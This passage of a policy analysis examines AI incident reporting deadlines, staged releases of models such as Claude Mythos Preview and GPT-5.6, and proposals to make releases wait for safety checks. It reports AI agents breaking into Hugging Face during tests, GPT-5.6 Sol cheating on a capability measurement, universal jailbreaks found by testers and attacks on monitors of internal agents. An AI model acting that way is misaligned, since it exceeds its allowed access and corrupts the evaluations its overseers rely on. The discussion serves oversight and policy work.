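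The larger problem is that some incidents never reach a database. Google knew about its three incidents in July but disclosed them only after the newspaper contacted it (Willison, 2026). Google said they did not warrant disclosure because the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped once it identified them as real. That standard is defensible for deciding what the public needs to know, but a database built on it would leave out near misses from which other developers could learn.

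Even a complete record of discovered incidents would make detection look faster than it is. For harms that began in April 2026, the longest lag anyone could have recorded by December was about eight months. The average lag leaves out harms that people will discover in 2027 or never discover at all.

Bulk reviews also distort incident counts, because they add many old incidents at once. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unwanted behaviour by its models, together with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported all six on the same day. Counting incidents by publication date would show a sudden increase in September because of the change in OpenAI's reporting.

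### When the legal clocks start

Governments have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which builds on California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

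| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report | Deadline if the clock had started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 25 July, as a cybersecurity breach |
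| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident occurred | 72 hours | 23 July, if the law had been in force |

The last column applies each rule to the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI traced to its own models on 20 July, as if the rule covered it. California's may not. That law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents' behaviour qualified.

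OpenAI told the public on 21 July, ten days after the agents first took Hugging Face's data. None of these deadlines would have expired by then, so none would have led to an earlier disclosure.

Each of these time limits starts when the developer learns something. The law limits how long the developer then takes to report, but not how long it takes to find out. Under the five-day European limit, a developer that finds a breach 100 days after it happens can report it on day 105 and still be on time.

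The reporting deadline gives developers an incentive to monitor their models less, because closer monitoring will uncover more incidents that they have to report. A developer that monitors less would still risk lawsuits and a worse scandal later, and most developers have their own reasons to know what their models are doing.

The European Code asks signatories to look for incidents. It suggests that they monitor police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems, but it does not say how soon they must notice an incident. These sources would also not have revealed the break-ins at Anthropic's two contacts, neither of which had detected anything. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months,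 but a summary can include only what the developer has assessed.

Lawmakers could start the clock when a developer had enough information that it should have recognised the incident, whether or not it did. For OpenAI, that might have meant 5 July, or even 27 June. This rule would give companies a reason to pass warnings quickly to people who understand them. It would also lead to disputes about what staff should have concluded from an ambiguous alert, and it would not help where nobody had seen any sign of trouble.

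Requiring developers to search their records at fixed intervals would limit detection lag more directly. If a developer reviewed its test runs every 30 days and each review took two days, it would find a recognisable incident after 17 days on average and 32 at most. This seems feasible, since Anthropic's staff found all three incidents within two days of starting their review. But reviewers find only what they know to look for, and Anthropic knew to look for unexpected internet access because OpenAI had just disclosed its own failure.

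## What releasing in stages did and did not achieve

A developer that expects to notice some faults late can limit the damage by giving the model to only a few people at first. In a staged release, the developer decides who gets access first, what to monitor while they use the model, and what result would stop it from giving more people access.

The first users might be a few dozen companies that have agreed to report problems. The developer reads their reports, checks its logs for misuse and lets outside testers keep looking for jailbreaks. Before it admits more people, it checks the results against a limit set in advance, such as one serious failure per million queries. If the model exceeds the limit, the developer admits no new users, fixes the problem and tests again.

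The delay can also benefit people outside the company. If a model is good at finding software flaws, for example, software makers can use the time to fix their products before attackers get a similar tool.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. Because the company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, it first published only the weights of a version with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. Each stage gave everyone a more capable model, whereas most later staged releases gave the same model to more people.

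During those nine months, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with universities that studied how convincing GPT-2's text was and whether extremists could exploit it. The company reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, so this doesn't show that the staging prevented any misuse. In August, two researchers from Brown University had published their own model of the same size, so OpenAI could no longer stop people from generating similar text by withholding its version.

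### How much harm a small first stage avoids

Suppose a model fails seriously once in a million queries, and someone notices and reports one failure in ten. The developer then receives an average of one report per 10 million queries. By the rule of three, the developer has a 95% chance of receiving a first report within 30 million queries, during which the model fails about 30 times.

If the model answers 100 million queries a day, it reaches 30 million in about seven hours. If the developer allows only 1% of that traffic, reaching 30 million takes 30 days. Either way, about 30 failures happen before the report, so a small first stage doesn't reduce the harm done before anyone notices.

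Releasing in stages does reduce the harm done after a problem is detected. If the developer needs three days to respond, the model fails another 300 times at full scale but only three times at 1% of that scale. Including the failures before detection, the totals are about 330 and 33.

In symbols, let *f* be the failure rate, *q* the share of failures that people report, *N* the number of queries a day and *R* the response time in days. By the time the developer has stopped the harm, the number of failures is about

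3 ÷ *q* + *f* × *N* × *R*

Only the second part depends on the amount of traffic, so staging saves most when the response is slow.

| Response time | Failures at full scale | Failures at 1% of traffic | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43 | 30 | 30% |
| 3 days | 330 | 33 | 90% |
| 30 days | 3,030 | 60 | 98% |

A small first stage helps a developer a lot if it needs weeks to retrain a model or replace a safeguard, but fairly little if it can withdraw the model within hours.

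The stage also has to last long enough. A 13-day stage has a 73% chance of producing at least one report at 1% of traffic, but a 12% chance at 0.1%. A developer that took the lack of reports as a sign that the model was working properly would then release it to everyone with the fault still in it. Choosing first users who report problems diligently would help. If they reported half of all failures, a first report would be 95% likely within six days at 1% of traffic, after about six failures.

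### Nine weeks with Claude Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company shared Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic gave access for defensive security work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and a public report within 90 days.

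Anthropic said it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer such models to all its users. It set no target for how many flaws its partners should fix and did not say how well the safeguards had to perform.

The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which came early, says that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

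Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), an email to a security mailing list, quotes the company's count of reported and patched flaws as of 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives the count as of 2 November, which covers flaws found by all its Claude models.

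| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Some of these reports will turn out to be wrong, because Anthropic sent many to maintainers without an independent check. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher, but a patch protects only the people who install it.

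Patching flaws had become slower than finding them. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies can patch their own code faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Nine weeks was also short by the software industry's standards. Someone who finds a flaw usually gives the maintainer 90 days before publishing it. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on 7 April, the maintainer would have had 27 days left when Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class, came out on 9 June.

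Anthropic based that launch on its new safeguards and did not wait for the patches. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced access for about 150 more organisations and said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for general release. A week later, Anthropic called its safeguards robust enough. Classifiers now passed requests about hacking to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June, but without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell what had changed in a week.

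The decision makes sense if the safeguards work, because attackers then can't use Fable 5 to exploit the unpatched flaws. But Anthropic's safeguards don't affect other companies' models. GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in one of Anthropic's tests, became available for download on 25 August, so defenders had a head start of about 20 weeks. Ten weeks after that, maintainers were known to have patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

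The head start probably achieved more inside the partner companies. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that at least 129,000 flaws had been verified under the project by October. The benefit is hard to measure because Anthropic's May update gave a total for the flaws its partners had found but not for those they had fixed.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic asked readers to trust it without seeing the details. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before users had installed a fix. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each flaw, which outsiders can later compare with the full description to confirm that Anthropic has not altered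 its findings, but they still have to wait for the evidence.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard a week earlier. It compares the 217 with all 37,966 possible flaws, most of which no outside security firm had reviewed, which makes the project look worse than counting only reported flaws would. Even so, most reported flaws had no known fix by Anthropic's own figures.

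VulnCheck also linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. *Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) describes attacks on a file-sharing program through a critical flaw that researchers had found with Mythos. The small number of flaws known to have been exploited doesn't show how many attacks the project prevented, because attackers may have had easier targets or victims may not have noticed.

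### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. Sol is the strongest of its three versions. According to Quartz, two White House offices asked for the staged release because the government wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available. Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that he hoped for a public release a couple of weeks later.

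About 20 organisations took part. They could use the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Other outsiders had used the model before these partners. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, the head of one software company said he had been testing it for months.

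Much of the safety testing also started before the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of the public release, reports that four private red-teaming organisations gained access on 3 June. They worked for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each one. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and writing attacks. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. A real attacker would probably need longer, because UK AISI had help that an attacker would lack, including immediate feedback on what the safeguards had detected.

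CAISI also examined the model between the two stages. Axios' *Scoop* reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, but Axios' account of the launch doesn't list them.

A comparison with OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives some clues. Both documents report how many high-risk test cases OpenAI's automatic monitor flagged.

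| Cybersecurity test cases flagged | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| From the user's request | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| From the model's answer | 81.0% | 79.8% |

The monitor became slightly better at detecting dangerous requests and slightly worse at detecting dangerous answers, though these differences may be too small to mean anything. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards in ways this test doesn't measure, such as by blocking the jailbreaks that testers reported. The July card also describes a more cautious approach to hacking requests and a way for users to retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Neither appears in the June card's summary, so they may be among Altman's changes.

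The July card contains more outside evidence, including UK AISI's findings on jailbreaks and on whether the model would sabotage safety research. The June card has no section on either topic. Readers therefore learned more by the time of the public release, though some of what they learned was less reassuring than the June card.

Much remained secret. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were. The system card summarises an internal report on the safeguards. OpenAI withheld the report itself, partly because the details could help attackers. The card doesn't describe the tests CAISI ran on the safeguards between the two stages.

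It is also unclear who decided that the preview could end. Axios' source said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying the government neither required nor granted permission and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI said it had limited access at the government's request. If a serious fault had appeared during the preview, outsiders couldn't have known whose job it was to stop the release.

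### What a short first stage can miss

Early partners use a model differently from the public. Anthropic's partners had to meet security requirements, and the government reviewed each of OpenAI's partners. Their work can reveal whether a safeguard blocks legitimate uses, but they have little reason to misuse the model. If they caused a certain failure only a hundredth as often as the public would, the time needed for a 95% chance of a report in the example with 1% of traffic would rise from 30 days to 3,000, or more than eight years.

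Red-teaming partly fills this gap, but it reveals less about how ordinary people will respond to a model. GPT-5.6's preview left out ChatGPT, so it couldn't show how the model would affect a lonely teenager who talked to it every night.

Some harms also take longer to appear than a release stage lasts. If people gradually lose a skill because they rely on a model, 13 days or even nine weeks may be too short to notice. Extending every preview to a year would delay the benefits for everyone and still might not show whether such harms occur, because a few dozen companies don't use a model the way the public does.

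A staged public release does not reduce dangers that arise inside the company. Limiting the number of customers could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

The two releases also lacked a clear rule for stopping.

| Release | First outside users | Time before the public release | Published condition for going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | 63 days, until Fable 5 | Strong enough safeguards, with no measure of strength |
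| GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations | 13 days | None |

If OpenAI had promised not to release GPT-5.6 until UK AISI completed a round of testing without finding a universal jailbreak, then on the published evidence it could not have launched the model on 9 July. That rule may be too strict, since OpenAI and Anthropic both doubt that anyone can rule out every jailbreak. A company could instead require that skilled testers need at least 100 hours to find one. GPT-5.6 would probably have failed that standard too, because the institute often needed only hours.

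Without such a rule, a stage mainly adds time. That time can still be valuable. Testers kept finding jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that OpenAI could fix, and Mozilla repaired Firefox while the public waited. But a stage can't inform the next decision if the company has already chosen the date and no result would change it. This matters most when the next step is irreversible, as when Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after opening the model to users. Altman's hope to launch GPT-5.6 within a couple of weeks was less binding, and OpenAI could have withdrawn the model afterwards.

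### Who gets in first

Selective access gives the chosen organisations an advantage. A large software company with early access to Mythos could repair its products and perhaps sell them as safer, while a smaller rival had to wait. People who depend on the rival's software would remain exposed.

Critics also distrust the way the government chose OpenAI's first customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports the concern that officials could favor some companies over others, because there were no published criteria and no way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calls the arrangement an "informal" licensing system. A White House official replied that the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. That leaves companies legally free to refuse a government request, but they may still find it hard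 to do so.

OpenAI agreed with part of the criticism. It said such a process should not become permanent because it keeps the best tools from users, including partners in other countries and people who defend computer systems.

The case for giving selected organisations access first is strongest when they can protect everyone else. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix a flaw in Windows, a small clinic that installs the update benefits without using Mythos itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction for a similar reason, that it would give the whole software industry time to prepare. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have been more equal, but attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders.

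Anthropic also widened the group in June, adding organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In October it opened three levels of access that security professionals could apply for. This partly addresses the complaint that it favoured large American companies, although those companies had already had the model for months.

The argument about protecting others is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 because OpenAI kept its partners' names secret. Outsiders can't judge whether the partners were well placed to protect other people or were simply customers the government was willing to approve. The preview lasted less than two weeks, so any commercial advantage was probably small.

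## Proposals to make the decision wait for the check

When Anthropic and OpenAI moved from limited previews to public releases in 2026, no published rule required them to wait for the result of any particular check. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The four main designs for giving safety checks time to finish differ most in what happens if a check is unfinished when the developer wants to go ahead.

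| Design | What triggers it | Who can stop the decision | If the check is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | A date, such as the end of training | Usually only the developer | The decision goes ahead when time is up |
| Earlier checks | Training or internal use | The developer's managers or board | The decision can go ahead |
| Cautious default | A test that can't rule out a danger | The developer | The decision goes ahead with stronger safeguards |
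| Release only on a result | A plan to train, use or release a model | A regulator, or the developer under its own rule | The decision waits |

### Fixed waiting periods

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites AI developers to show the government their most powerful models before releasing them. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, explains that national security agencies will set up classified tests to decide which models qualify. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the government can extend that access to partners it selects.

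Taking part is voluntary, and the order gives the government no veto over a launch. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer only three. A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, about the length the EU's Code of Practice recommends for most tests. A test of that length would have to start at once, and the developer would have almost no time to act on the findings.

Anthropic's waiting period applies to a different decision. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable (Amodei, 2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei described it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as one of the steps the company was already taking, and also proposed principles for a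 law. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, and Amodei calls the company's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait than Anthropic's own 14 days. His proposal, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), is for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with a government agency able to extend the period substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) treats the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

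The legal limit would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer that improved its models in small steps could argue that none of them qualified. Anthropic's version has another gap because it exempts safety work. That presumably includes hacking tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

A waiting period of any length also ends whether or not the tests are finished. The table uses the lateness formula to show how many days early or late some of the checks described earlier would be for the end of each waiting period. It assumes that testers start on the first day and managers need four days to decide.

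| Check and its length | 14-day wait | 30-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon estimate, 14 days | 4 late | 12 early | 42 early | 72 early |
| Test of 20 business days, 28 days | 18 late | 2 late | 28 early | 58 early |
| Laboratory sessions of the trial with 153 novices, 57 days | 47 late | 31 late | 1 late | 29 early |
| The same trial up to publication, 237 days | 227 late | 211 late | 181 late | 151 late |

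These are favourable assumptions, since software breaks and testers are often busy with another model. A fixed period can also be too long. If an automated test takes two days and managers take four more to decide, a 90-day wait delays the model by another 84 days without adding to the test result.

Setting aside time for testing does not guarantee that an assessment will be published before a model is released. Z.AI set aside two weeks for testing GLM-5.3, but CAISI's assessment came out 23 days after the model's weights.

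An advantage of fixed periods is that outsiders can easily tell whether a company has kept to one, but they can't easily tell whether its tests were adequate. A rule could set a minimum wait and extend it until named tests are finished.

### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic has also postponed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

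Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, a condition the company judges itself. It says the delay has helped it move staff to security and monitoring and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much the delay would slow dangerous AI. Lifland, who works there, gives a median of only two to three days. The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic's research would continue during the six weeks, so the company could start its next training run with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

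The same group expects more from waiting periods that apply to every new model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on modeling something that has never happened, so the contrast between a single delay and a repeated one is more informative than the exact numbers.

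The delay can also give safety checks much more than two to three extra days. If Anthropic commits to a training run 42 days later, every check of its security or its training methods has 42 more days to finish before that decision. Tests of the finished model gain no time, because their start and their deadline both move by 42 days. The delay can therefore help secure the weights, even if it hardly changes when dangerous abilities arrive.

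### Evaluators inside the company

Testers can also finish sooner if they start earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees so they can examine training and internal use as well as the finished model.

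Two early trials suggest that this can work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and found several unknown weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before they caused an incident. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but this could only explain harm already done. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

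On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI. This was to include desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Ten days later, OpenAI said outsiders would assess models during training, but named no partner and gave no terms. It announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

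| Organisation | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; free contact only with pre-approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
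| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but finds the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Staff often know about problems that an outsider would not think to look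 for.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The agreements also give outsiders more access than they usually had. Apollo will see unreleased models, training checkpoints and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

The limits on publication may matter more to the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. Apollo can report what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

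Evaluators who start during training may still not finish before release. The system card for GPT-6.2 is dated 17 November, the day after OpenAI announced the agreements, so the new assessments can hardly have informed that launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, so a quarterly report could come too late for a model's launch. Evaluators would have to warn the company as soon as they found a serious problem, without waiting for the report.

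Embedded evaluators also need someone to act on their warnings. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The conditions are independence, several evaluating organisations, openness, protection from retaliation and privileged access. They do not include a power to stop a release. Apollo Research warns in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and to a government body if other safeguards fail.

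Payment can weaken independence too. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to provide embedded evaluators. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The forum's conditions would exclude evaluators that do significant other business with the developer. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist.

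### Stronger safeguards until the risk is ruled out

A developer can also go ahead before it has a clear answer, but take the precautions that a bad result would require. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. It had not established that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons, but it could not rule this out.

Under its safety policy, Anthropic tested models to see whether they were far enough below set danger thresholds to keep the ordinary safeguards. It began with a short assessment and did comprehensive testing where needed. Testers also had to consider whether widely available improvements made after training might push a model over a threshold. An inconclusive result therefore counted against keeping the ordinary safeguards.

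The later trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use Claude Opus 4, shows why this can be better than waiting. Its results came out almost nine months after the model's release and were inconclusive on the main question. If Anthropic had waited for a clear answer from such a trial, it would have kept Opus 4 off the market until newer models had replaced it.

OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it tightened security before it knew whether GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities, and the cautious assumption was correct.

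The wait-or-release example gives a rough estimate of what stronger safeguards could save. When the model had a 5% chance of a severe flaw and the company could withdraw it, waiting a month saved an expected $6 million and cost $10 million. Suppose stronger safeguards prevent 80% of the $200 million of damage that a flawed model would do in that month, but reduce the model's benefit by 5%. They save an expected $8 million (0.05 × 0.8 × $200 million) and cost $0.5 million.

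The result depends on the 80% figure, and safeguards don't work equally well against every danger. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment, and filters are nearly useless for published weights. The developer also has to have the safeguards ready before the doubtful result arrives.

A cautious default can also remove the pressure to finish the test. Once a company is earning money from a model released with stronger safeguards, its managers have less reason to pay for a long test, especially if the result might force them to withdraw the model. A deadline for the test would help, with a rule for what happens if the company misses it.

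### No release without a result

The strictest design withholds the model until a named test is finished and someone has accepted the result. Drug regulation works this way, since a company can't normally sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed its trials. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei compared AI to medicines, cars and aircraft in June, when Anthropic proposed mandatory tests for catastrophic risks and penalties linked to a developer's global revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that at least one qualified independent evaluator should publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports.

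Amodei's November proposal would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test the models, and the government could then stop a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Because the assessments begin before internal use, the proposal would cover some dangers for which a check before public launch comes too late.

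Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The government ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 without giving details of its concern, which shows the need for such a process.

Even a good process must define what counts as a completed result. Testers can finish every planned experiment and still not know whether a model is safe. METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably because the model cheated, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. A law requiring a clear result from every tester could have delayed either release indefinitely, but if the law required only a completed report, an uninformative one would satisfy it.

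Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland doubts that officials can avoid contested judgement calls, but still supports giving them the power to block. The alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than make each step depend on proof of adequate safety. Officials can measure computing power more easily than safety, but a limit on it, like a fixed waiting period, has the weakness that it does not depend on test results.

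Companies that adopt such a rule voluntarily can also abandon it. Anthropic once pledged to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company could not be sure it would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic replaced the pledge with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's later policy lists the company's own plans separately from the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

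Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause is due to last until the company's classifiers for detecting misuse improve. The decision to release therefore depends on progress instead of a date, but outsiders would need a published measure of that improvement to know when Anthropic had met its own condition.

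Annual audits are a weaker form of outside control. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor once a year to check their compliance. Such an audit can reveal that a company habitually skips its own tests, but it will come too late for most of that year's releases.

### Queues and lost benefits

If every release needs a result, developers may have to wait for testers as well as for tests. Suppose one team can test one model at a time and takes four weeks over each, so it can handle 13 models a year. If *n* models arrive at random times during the year, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait before testing begins at

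4 × *n* ÷ (2 × (13 − *n*)) weeks

The average wait is about a week and a half for six models a year, nearly seven weeks for ten and 24 weeks for twelve. At twelve, the team can keep up on average, but it has so little spare time that any cluster of releases causes a long delay. A second team would cut the average wait to less than a week.

Testers already struggle to keep up with voluntary work, so the objection is serious. Lawmakers can shorten the queue by limiting which developers have to join it. Anthropic (2026) would apply its proposed rules only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Lawmakers could also exempt minor updates. But GPT-4o's flattery came from an update that OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle, so the exemption would let some harmful changes through.

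Users also lose the benefits of a model while it waits. During the suspension of Fable 5, the White House adviser David Sacks called for both a fix and a quick return to general release. His position implies that each day without the model is a loss, and a mandatory wait would cause that loss even when a model has no flaw.

The delay for users doesn't necessarily grow with every release. If a developer holds each model for 30 days while working on the next, users are always 30 days behind, however many models it releases a year. Delays can add up when the wait comes before a model is used for capabilities research, because each model helps to build the next. This may explain why Lifland's group expects a 14-day wait to postpone the later of its two milestones by about four weeks.

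Rules can also require the longest waits only for irreversible steps, such as publishing weights. Meanwhile, a general release would give users most of the benefit, but people who need to run or alter the model themselves would have to wait.

### Competition with China

Every design that causes delay faces the objection that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. Amodei accepts part of this objection, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

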